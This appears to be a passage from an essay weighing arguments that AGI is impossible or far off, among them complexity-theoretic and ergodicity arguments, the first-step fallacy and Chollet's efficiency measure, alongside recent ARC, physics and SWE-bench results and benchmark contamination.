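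Van Rooij and colleagues argue that any AI system engineers produce in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that behaves unlike people in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks. They extend this claim to single abilities such as language and reasoning. They also deny that engineers could build a mind piece by piece, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would also produce the whole quickly, which they argue is impossible.

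### What the theorem leaves open

The main reply is *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), by Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto. Guerzhoy argues that the proof concerns a different problem from the one the original paper describes. That paper describes D as the distribution of human behaviour in various situations, but its proof allows D to be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly.

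The difference matters when the proof gives M the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, because those samples need not have anything to do with people. A method could work well on human behaviour but fail on these samples. It would then not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

The proof does work if M has to succeed on every such distribution, as the appendix to the original paper requires. But M then has to learn any quickly computable function from examples, which is much harder than learning to behave like a person. Computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s that some such functions are too hard to learn. A cryptographic hash function, for instance, is quick to compute, but it scrambles its input so thoroughly that a learner who saw only inputs and outputs would have little hope of predicting the output for a new input.

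Human behaviour is much more structured than that. Chess players make legal moves, and writers mostly follow the grammar of their language. A learner can use such patterns, so a proof that AGI is intractable would have to show that these patterns do not help enough. Guerzhoy finds no such argument in the paper.

He also shows that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. Replacing "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" throughout the proof leaves the mathematics unchanged and implies that learning to classify the photographs is intractable, although a neural network learned to do it in 2012.

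Guerzhoy also gives a simpler example, in which a learner has to separate pictures whose average brightness is below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, from brighter ones. This is easy for pictures of any size, but the proof would apply to it as well. A defender of the theorem might object to the ImageNet example because ImageNet is a fixed collection, while intractability is about what happens as problems grow, but that objection doesn't apply here.

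The underlying mistake is to treat worst-case hardness as if it applied to every case. A problem is hard in the worst case if every fast method fails on some inputs, and other inputs may still be easy. The standard example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes a whole formula true. Nobody knows a method that is fast on every SAT formula. But consider a formula in which each bracket contains only two variables:

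**(A or B) and (not A or B) and (not B or C)**

If B is false, the first bracket requires A to be true and the second requires A to be false, so B must be true. The last bracket then requires C to be true, and A can be true or false. A computer can quickly settle any formula of this kind, known as a 2-SAT formula, by following chains of forced choices like these. This works even with a thousand variables, which have 2^1000 possible combinations of values. The hardness of SAT in general therefore does not make 2-SAT formulas intractable. In the same way, a theorem about all distributions does not show whether the distribution of human behaviour is a hard one.

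Complexity theory could still be relevant to whether AGI can be built. A forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, claims that it has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or human abilities, because its results mostly concern fully general solutions. But modern encryption depends on problems that seem hard in typical cases as well as in the worst ones. If someone showed that learning human behaviour resembled breaking a good cipher, machine learning would be a hopeless route to AGI.

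The theorem also sets such a low standard of accuracy that a trivial program can meet it for some human behaviour. Suppose a program has to predict the next word of an English text from a vocabulary of 50,000 words. A program that always answers "the" will be right about one time in twenty, while a random guess will be right one time in 50,000. The program beats chance by the required margin on texts of any length, but nobody would call it intelligent. A proof about real human behaviour would therefore need a higher standard of accuracy as well as a description of what people do.

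One possible way to repair van Rooij and colleagues' proof is to argue that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, including encryption, so some of their behaviour must be unlearnable. Guerzhoy answers that people who work by hand write down intermediate steps, which would make the learning easier. If the examples leave out those steps and the secret key, the task is impossible but uninteresting. An AGI should be able to encrypt a message when given the key, but it does not have to guess the output of a cipher whose key it has never seen, since no person could do that either.

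A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive biases, a learning method's built-in preferences for some patterns over others. Convolutional neural networks, the type that succeeded on ImageNet, learn well from photographs partly because they look for the same local features in every part of a picture. Guerzhoy allows that people may never find suitable biases for AGI, but says nobody has proved they won't. He does not claim to have shown that AGI is tractable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable.

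Children start with biases that evolution supplied and learn to talk and behave like the people around them within a few years. This gives some reason to think that human behaviour is not a worst case for a learner. It shows that a physical learner can have good enough biases, but not that engineers can find equally good ones.

The theorem also assumes that the builder, Dr Ingenia, learns from samples of behaviour. Most definitions require AGI to perform as well as people, which it could do without resembling them. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess without examples of human play. Engineers who used trial and error, or detailed measurements of brains, would have information that Dr Ingenia lacks.

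Van Rooij has not publicly answered this criticism in detail in her later work. She had earlier suggested on social media that the proof's restriction to distributions a computer can sample quickly is important. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction excludes too little, since it still allows hash functions. His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the theorem.

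In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 paper in a psychology journal, van Rooij and Guest restate the theorem without discussing the objection. They write that the sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. The theorem could not support that claim even if it applied to human behaviour, because intractability describes how the work grows with *n*, not how many years it would take for any particular *n*.

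They have another reason for pessimism that does not depend on the theorem. Researchers have found that existing computational models of abilities such as planning and reasoning are either tractable but narrow, or general but intractable. This is stronger evidence that general intelligence is hard to explain than that it is hard to build, because a general model is usually intractable only if it has to give the right answer in every case, which people don't do.

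### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have a different argument, which they say is not about computing speed or hardware at all. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022, argues that AGI is mathematically impossible. They answered their critics in October 2026 in an essay, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026). William Rapaport, who works at the same university as Smith, reviewed the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) and set out its argument as a series of premises. In brief, it runs as follows:

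1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. Nobody can make a mathematical model that adequately predicts what a complex system will do.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires such a model.
4. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

They use "complex system" to mean one that has many parts, exchanges energy with its surroundings, changes its own make-up over time, and behaves differently in different contexts. They contrast it with a "logic system", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture.

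Their formal argument depends on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over many separate runs:

**lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]**

X(t) is the value of some quantity at time *t*. The left side is its average along a single run, and E[X] is its average over all possible runs. Rolling a fair die is ergodic, because one person who rolls it 6,000 times and 6,000 people who roll it once each will both get an average of about 3.5. Picking at random between a coin with two heads and a coin with two tails, then tossing that coin forever, is non-ergodic, because half of all tosses over many people come up heads, but each person sees only heads or only tails.

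Landgrebe and Smith take a less obvious example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins and loses equally often has her wealth multiplied by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, a loss of about 5% a round.

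After two rounds, a player who began with $100 has $225, $90, $90 or $36, all equally likely. The average is $110.25, although three of the four outcomes are losses. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,000 because a few players win enormous amounts, but the median player has about 52 cents, and only around 14% of players have more than they started with.

The gamble shows that a group's average can be a poor guide to what happens to one member. It doesn't show that mathematics cannot handle non-ergodic processes, because a few lines of arithmetic describe this one completely. A learner that recorded the multipliers instead of the wealth would soon find that 1.5 and 0.6 come up equally often, and could give the correct odds for any later round. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is easy to model but say that real complex systems are not, because such systems lack recurring patterns.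 That claim needs its own evidence, and human life contains many recurring patterns, including grammar, habits and working hours.

Landgrebe and Smith connect ergodicity with AI through a standard assumption in machine learning, that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. A learning method reduces its errors on the training examples. If the assumption holds, the method is suitable, and there is enough training data, theory guarantees similar performance on new examples. The two argue that people and their surroundings keep changing, so an AI system in use will always face a different distribution from the one it learned from, and its good results in training don't guarantee good results in use.

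Such changes do cause errors, as when a spam filter trained on last year's messages misses some of the tricks spammers use this year. But a process can be non-ergodic without changing in this way. Someone who has tossed the two-headed coin a hundred times, for example, can predict the next toss perfectly. A system may also work well without a guarantee that it will.

If the lack of a guarantee ruled out intelligence, it would rule out human intelligence too. People learn from a limited past in a changing world, and no theorem ensures that what they learned at school will help them in a new job or a foreign country. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they define intelligence as this ability. They are also materialists, so they believe the brain does this by physical means. They might answer that brains do it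 without running a mathematical model, while computers can only run such models. The dispute would then be about whether a computer can do what a brain does, and ergodicity would no longer help to settle it.

### Their objections to the argument from physics

Landgrebe and Smith also respond to the claim that a computer could simulate a brain, pointing out that the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is a conjecture. But the argument for AGI needs the principle to hold only for brains.

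Their more practical objection is that nobody could obtain the information the simulation would need. They do not deny that a computer could calculate a brain's behaviour from the right equations and starting state. But they estimate that a brain contains about 10^26 interacting particles, and it constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. No instrument could measure all those particles in a living person. Storing one byte for each particle would take 100 trillion one-terabyte disks, and a full quantum description would take vastly more.

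This is a strong objection to copying a particular brain particle by particle, but it is much weaker against Chalmers's emulation argument, which needs only approximate patterns of behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith also accept that their position is compatible with simulation being possible in principle, so their argument is about feasibility, even though they speak of mathematical impossibility.

They add that even an exact simulation would follow only one path of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. This is true, but a living person also follows only one path and can be intelligent without being able to predict the world. If a simulated brain handled input from cameras and microphones as well as a person handles sights and sounds, it would meet any definition of AGI based on performance.

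### Does an AGI need a perfect model?

Rapaport criticises the book for using "cannot" in two senses. A program that solves the halting problem cannot exist because its existence would be a contradiction, whereas people may just not know how to model a complex system. The book asserts logical impossibility, but he finds evidence only that people don't know how to make such models. For instance, it says that complex systems do not meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model", but someone might discover a new type.

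The book does consider this possibility, but replies that the discovery would have to go further than Newton and Leibniz's invention of calculus, and that leading figures such as the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg had ruled it out. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and notes that people before calculus could not have imagined calculus either. He adds that a textbook on complex systems, which the book itself cites, rejects the view that such systems are incomprehensible and describes them as "algorithmic".

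Rapaport also doubts that an AGI would need an exact model. Human drivers lack the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, which the book says self-driving cars need. People also ask routine questions when someone urgently needs help and fail to understand puns, as the book warns a machine with an inadequate model of language might. Rapaport draws on the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued in 1985 that every model has to leave things out, and that anyone who tried to attend to everything would be unable to act.

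Landgrebe and Smith reply in the book that even an approximate model of a complex system will fail, because its predictions move away from reality exponentially fast. Small errors do grow quickly in many systems, which is why detailed weather forecasts are of little use beyond a couple of weeks. But a person or a robot can keep checking what is happening. A driver who slightly misjudges a bend corrects the steering a moment later, before the error has time to grow.

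The book claimed that it was impossible "to even begin to collect" the data needed to train a neural network that could respond appropriately in any conversation. Rapaport observed in 2023 that ChatGPT could arguably already do so, although he denied that it understood what it was saying.

The 2026 essay, which also disputes the value of benchmark scores, predicts that machines will not cope with sequences of words or symbols absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, since almost any long conversation with a chatbot contains sequences that nobody has written before. The authors probably mean a deeper kind of novelty. They propose testing machines on constantly renewed material that developers have kept out of training, and they expect the machines to fail. But they acknowledge that current models show some measurable ability on tests designed to exclude material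 from the training data.

### Building without a model

The premise that engineers must emulate a brain is the least plausible part of Landgrebe and Smith's argument. Rapaport compares them to someone who says nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. There may be other ways to build AGI, just as a rocket was another way to reach the moon. Rapaport suggests combining machine learning with explicit rules for common sense, but he doesn't prove that this would work. The comparison reveals a gap in the impossibility argument without showing that AGI is feasible.

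Engineers often build things that they cannot fully model. Rapaport points out that Landgrebe and Smith themselves count steam engines and computers as complex systems, and people build both. People can also sometimes predict things that they cannot explain. Van Rooij and Guest note that people made accurate tide tables long before they knew what caused the tides. They use this example to argue that an AI system which predicts human behaviour does not thereby explain it. Their warning to psychologists is fair, but an engineer may need only the prediction.

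Language models are another example. Their developers choose a network's design and a measure of success, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, without anyone writing down how people produce sentences. Landgrebe and Smith describe the result as a partial model found by an optimisation method. If so, people can obtain useful models that they could not have written and do not fully understand, and the remaining question is how much such models can do.

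Evolution produced the human brain without foresight or understanding, so making a brain does not require a model of one. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that evolution tested real organisms in the real world for billions of years, which engineers cannot do. That would be an argument about how much work building AGI takes, and it would need an estimate of how much of evolution's work engineers have to repeat.

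*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) uses evolution to argue against claims of intractability in general. If no physical process can tractably produce creatures with human-level language, Guerzhoy argues, then either Earth was exponentially lucky to produce them or P = NP. P = NP would mean that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most computer scientists think it is false, but Guerzhoy finds it easier to believe than such luck.

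A sceptic's third option is to drop the claim that the problem is intractable and say only that solving it takes very large resources. Human intelligence may have evolved by luck, and this possibility weakens Guerzhoy's argument as it did Chalmers's evolutionary argument. Guerzhoy's argument still counts against the claim that producing human-level intelligence is intractable by every method, but not against the narrower claim that learning from samples of human behaviour is intractable, because evolution had no human behaviour to learn from.

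## The distance from narrow systems to general intelligence

Many sceptics say that AGI is a long way off, rather than impossible, and that success with narrow systems has not brought it measurably closer. A chess engine can go from grandmaster to superhuman strength without getting any better at conversation. If language models are like chess engines in this respect, their rising test scores are a poor guide to when people will build AGI.

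### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy" for treating every success in AI as a step towards general intelligence. He took the term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher on machine translation. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Dreyfus's description of researchers who think they are "inching along a continuum" with AI at its end, so that even a trivial improvement counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, said this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Hubert Dreyfus published his first attack on AI in 1965 and returned to the argument in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012).

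Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum as the first of four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI. Her examples of supposed first steps toward general intelligence are Deep Blue, IBM's Watson system and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. She agrees with Dreyfus that the unexpected obstacle has always been common sense, the background knowledge that people use without noticing. In the 1980s, for instance, programmers built "expert systems" from rules that specialists wrote down. The rules left out the common sense that the specialists also relied on, so the programs often failed in unfamiliar situations.

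Mitchell adds that people misjudge progress in AI because they assess a task's difficulty by how hard it is for humans. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He thought this was because perception and movement had evolved over a billion years, while deliberate reasoning was a thin and recent addition. If so, the achievements that impress people most may be among the easier parts of building general intelligence.

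The mathematician and AI researcher Seymour Papert, an early opponent of Dreyfus, singled out in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) Dreyfus's argument that a computer could not be expected to move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024, a Google DeepMind robot arm won 13 of 29 matches against human players. That refutes the ping-pong prediction but not the first-step fallacy argument, because a robot that plays only ping-pong is another narrow system.

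A better reply is that language models are not narrow in the way Deep Blue was. The AI researcher Richard Ngo made this point in a 2021 forum discussion of *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. He agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited training data, such as the computer game StarCraft, and tasks with very little. But he thought it misleading to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, because it could do few-shot learning. A user could type a few examples of a new task, such as English words with their French translations, and GPT-3 would continue the pattern without further training, which Deep Blue could not do.

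*Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”* accepts that the fallacy is real but roughly estimates how far chess programs and GPT-3 are from general intelligence. If chess is 0.001% of general intelligence and GPT-3 is 1%, then GPT-3 is a factor of 1,000 above chess and a factor of 100 below general intelligence. The reviewer guessed these percentages, so the calculation shows only how someone could accept Dreyfus's point about chess and still think that GPT-3 was a large step.

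The first-step fallacy is a sound objection to inferring generality from success at one task. It cannot establish how far away AGI is or that a particular system is a dead end. A better test would be whether a single system improves at many unrelated tasks, including ones its developers did not prepare it for.

### The complexity brake

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in MIT Technology Review that scientists would not learn enough about the mind for machines to surpass all human abilities by 2045. Their article, "The Singularity Isn't Near", responded to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to reach that point by then and calls it the singularity.

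AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out Allen and Greaves' argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. They saw three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought none would succeed by 2045.

Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each further advance takes more work. *Existential risk from AI* includes their claim that nobody can create the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. They also held that breakthroughs in fields such as neuroscience, nuclear fusion and cancer research do not arrive on schedule.

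Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that Allen was missing the overall pattern by focusing on details. He wrote that someone simulating a pancreas can study one cell closely, work out what it does, and apply the result to large groups of similar cells. He argued that the brain is similarly repetitive because its design has to fit in the genome. He estimated that the genome contains about 50 million bytes after compression, and that about half of that concerns the brain. This limits how much information the brain's initial design can contain, but not how much an adult has learned, and a short design can still be very hard to work out.

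Engineers may not need to understand the brain to build general intelligence. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. Nobody has yet copied a human brain this way, but developers have since built language models without a deep theory of cognition. The complexity brake may still slow neuroscience, but it limits AI only as far as AI depends on neuroscience.

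Allen and Greaves also applied their "complexity brake" argument to AI research. AI Impacts objects that they gave too little evidence about the rate of progress in either field. Showing that researchers will miss a particular date requires measuring how fast they are progressing and how far they have to go, not just claiming that progress is slow and the goal is distant. Few good measurements of either existed in 2011.

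### Is AGI like faster-than-light travel?

Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, wrote in The Guardian that the gulf between present computing and human-level AI is as wide as the one between present space flight and practical faster-than-light flight. In *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*, Winfield (2014) also uses faster-than-light travel to criticize the habit of singling out an unlikely possibility and worrying about it at length. He asks readers to imagine that people might invent such travel within 100 years. If he then described all the ways they could misuse it, he suggests, readers would forget about climate change and demand an immediate halt to the research.

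The comparison fails as a claim about physics. In Einstein's special theory of relativity, the energy needed to accelerate a ship of mass *m* from rest to speed *v* is

**E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)**

and *c* is the speed of light. At 99% of the speed of light, E is about 6 times *mc*². At 99.99% it is about 70 times *mc*², and as *v* approaches *c* it grows without limit, so no finite amount of fuel is enough. Speculative schemes for bending space-time around a ship need forms of matter that nobody has found. Nobody has ever observed an object travelling faster than light, whereas there are about eight billion working human brains.

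The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram drew this distinction before Winfield did. In *Stephen Wolfram Q&A* (2012), he guessed that faster-than-light travel is "outright impossible", at least as people currently think of it, but that AI would arrive gradually.

Even if Winfield meant only the size of the gap, that size matters differently if physics forbids crossing it. A fairer comparison would be with something that nature already does and that people were trying to do by other means.

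The comparison with powered flight favours optimists. Birds showed that objects heavier than air can fly. Early in the nineteenth century, George Cayley proposed a fixed wing for lift and a separate source of propulsion, instead of flapping wings that did both. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, before anyone fully understood how birds fly. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* recounts Allen and Greaves's point that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight. They were right, but the Wright brothers built their aircraft without such a simulation.

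Nuclear fusion is a less encouraging comparison. The Sun shows that fusion can release energy, and physicists have understood the basic process since the 1930s. In 2022, an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion experiment than its lasers delivered to the fuel, though the lasers drew about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the fusion released. No fusion power station sells electricity yet. The Sun holds its fuel together by gravity, which engineers cannot copy on Earth, just as AI developers cannot repeat billions of years of evolution in the real world.

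Nature offered existence proofs for both flight and fusion, in birds and stars, but only flight has become practical. So the existence of brains doesn't settle how long AGI will take. In its last years before success, flight stood out for a series of measurable partial results, including gliders that carried a person. Judging how close AGI is requires similar evidence from AI.

In *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (Robohub, 2014), Winfield argued that human intelligence depends on having a body and on years of development and nurture. He compared relying on more computing power to trying to build a cathedral with plenty of marble but no design. The 2029 deadline has not passed, and his standard includes social and emotional intelligence in a robot. He also called the ability to apply learning to completely different problems an "elusive goal". Researchers have since tried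 to measure this ability.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), then a researcher at Google, argues that high scores can be misleading because developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a given task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned the game using a general ability that would also help with other tasks. A chess program can play well because its developers built in their knowledge of chess, or because it played millions of games. Chollet concludes that skill at a single task is never proof of intelligence, unless the task is itself to acquire many new skills.

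He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Without its weights and averages over different ways of learning, his formula amounts to

**intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]**

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the information it gets from practice. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the test goes beyond that practice. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. If the first used 10 units of priors and experience and the second used 1,000, their efficiency scores on that task are 0.05 and 0.0005, so the first is a hundred times more efficient.

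Bouchard (2025), in *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence*, compares how quickly DeepMind's AlphaStar and a human professional learn StarCraft II. AlphaStar reached the top league after imitating human games and then playing the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself. Bouchard calculates that even if a professional practised for 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35, about 23 years in total, the human would still learn more than 2,500 times faster. This comparison leaves out the abilities that the player got from evolution, such as vision, but AlphaStar had some outside help too.

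There are two main replies to Chollet. One is that his definition of intelligence is too narrow. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that acquiring skill efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all intelligence is. The other is that how efficiently a system learns may not matter if AGI is defined by performance. An employer does not care how many games or documents a system needed in training if it now does the job well and cheaply.

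That reply works only if developers can train a system in advance on every skill it will need. Bouchard points out that there are almost no recordings of psychotherapy sessions, mainly for privacy reasons, and that important negotiations happen in private. Many jobs also keep changing. A system that learns slowly would struggle in all these cases, so efficient learning matters for performance too.

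### What the ARC tests measure

Chollet designed a test to go with his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill in every enclosed shape. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Puzzles use only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry, and each has its own rule, so memorised answers should not help.

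ARC-AGI-2 keeps this format but has harder rules, which often involve several steps or depend on context. People take about 300 seconds on an average puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to experiment, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The games contain no words or familiar symbols, and most take a person only a few minutes.

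The score depends on the number of actions. For each completed level, it is roughly

**score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²**

with a small allowance for beating the human figure. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI system needs 20, the system scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Levels it does not finish score nothing, and later levels count for more. Squaring the ratio heavily penalises a system that wins by trying everything.

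*ARC-AGI-3* reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. The foundation rejected games that fewer people finished. The human figure in the formula comes from a middling player among those who completed the level. An average visitor to the testing centre would therefore score below 100%.

AI systems improved very quickly on both tests:

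| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 79% | – |

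Chollet and colleagues (2025) report the o3 score in *ARC-AGI-2*, and ARC Prize reports the Opus 4.5 score. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists the result for GPT-5.2 Pro, which cost $15.72 a puzzle. Of the four models that *ARC-AGI-3* tested at launch, Opus 4.6 scored highest and xAI's Grok-4.20 scored lowest, at 0.1%. The scores for GPT-6 Astra are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes ARC Prize's results for version 6.2 in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and gives the Fable score in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

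The two setups use different software around the model to control its tools and what it remembers between requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* calls this software the harness. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward notes that it chooses to keep. The adapted harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

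Some harnesses contain so much human help that a high score is weak evidence of the model's own ability. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The harness OpenAI's models used is different because it preserves memory, which is useful for almost any task. The adapted score is a better guide to what OpenAI's system can do, though the standard score is better for comparing models from different companies.

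Even 70.3% is closer to human performance than it sounds. A system that finished every level but took 20% more actions than the human figure would score about 69%. A system that matched the human figure on most levels and failed the rest could get the same score, so the total alone is not enough to tell which happened. ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It did this partly by writing down a game's rules in its own compact notation.

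These results undermine the claim that AI systems cannot learn unfamiliar tasks from little experience. They do not show that the systems learn as efficiently as people in Chollet's full sense, because the score does not count what a model learned in training or the computation it uses between moves. GPT-6 Astra's run in the standard setup cost $26,000, or about $470 for each of the 55 games. But extensive training can evidently prepare a system to learn quickly later, much as evolution and childhood prepare an adult. Developers may be able to use training to produce the ability to learn as well as individual skills.

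Aguilera Briones warns that tests like these games may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than learning in general. Researchers also disagree about what makes the games hard for machines. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines the scores. The ARC Prize Foundation had concluded that perception was not the limit, because a model with the right handmade strategy could play some of the games through the same interface. If perception matters most, scores may have risen partly because models read grids better, not because they reason better.

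### Breadth within one model

Deep Blue's strength at chess did not carry over to anything else, whereas GPT-6 Astra does well in fields that have little in common with coloured grids. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports leading results in software engineering, cybersecurity and the use of ordinary computer programs, and a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics.

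For *TheoPhysEval*, a more informative test of one such field, physicists (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 research calculations in theoretical physics whose answers nobody had published. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the mistakes turned out to be in the human solutions.

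Fifty problems provide some evidence of reliability. A system with a long-run success rate of 90% would solve 49 or more out of 50 only about 3% of the time, so the true rate is probably above 90%. However, the problems were well defined. A physicist had already decided what to calculate and knew there was an answer. Choosing a worthwhile problem is often the harder part of research.

GPT-6.2 Astra can also control a robot, at least in simulation. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. A specialised robot controller might do better at these tasks, but it could not also do theoretical physics.

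This is the kind of evidence needed to answer the first-step fallacy objection. Climbing a taller tree does not help a monkey reach the moon because it provides none of the other things the monkey would need. In contrast, the same family of models has improved at mathematics, programming, unfamiliar games and robot control. This makes the comparison with Deep Blue much less convincing than it was in 2021, but it does not prove that further improvement will reach AGI, since all these tasks might share features that other human work lacks.

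### Contaminated benchmarks

A high score on a benchmark means little if the system has already seen the answers. Researchers call a benchmark contaminated when its questions or solutions appear in a model's training data. Landgrebe and Smith base their case against test scores mainly on contamination, and their best example is SWE-bench, which tests whether AI systems can fix real bugs in published software.

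OpenAI had relied on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of these problems that people had checked for quality. The best systems scored about 80%. In February 2026, the company announced that it would stop reporting results on it. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), including tests that rejected working solutions. The audit also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

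Tests that reject working solutions make a system look less capable than it is, and memorised solutions make it look more capable. The 59.4% applies only to the problems that OpenAI chose to audit, which were the ones most likely to be faulty. If no other problems were flawed, the share in the whole set would be 82 out of 500, or about 16%.

Leading models at first scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a test built partly from private software, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the Pro problems were also longer and more difficult, so contamination explains only part of the gap, and nobody knows how much.

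"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes a related problem with Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. This inflates results even without cheating. If ten versions are equally good and chance typically moves each score by 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average.

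Training can also inflate scores on the ARC tests, even though their official questions are private. A company can generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them, and train it on the correct solutions. *ARC-AGI-3* says this has probably happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 may therefore overstate how well GPT-6.2 Astra handles new types of puzzle. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made its private games differ more from the public ones, but companies have had since March to train models on similar games.

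Unpublished problems largely avoid this objection. A model cannot have memorised the answers to the physics calculations in *TheoPhysEval* if they had never appeared anywhere. GPT-6 Astra also solved some problems correctly where the human solution was wrong, so a leaked copy of that solution would not have given it the right answer. Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail tests on new material of this kind, but GPT-6 Astra did not, at least in theoretical physics.

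New proofs avoid the problem of copied solutions even more clearly, because no solution existed to copy. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Computer scientists had looked for such a method for decades. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the three as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers checked the proof and made it simpler and clearer.

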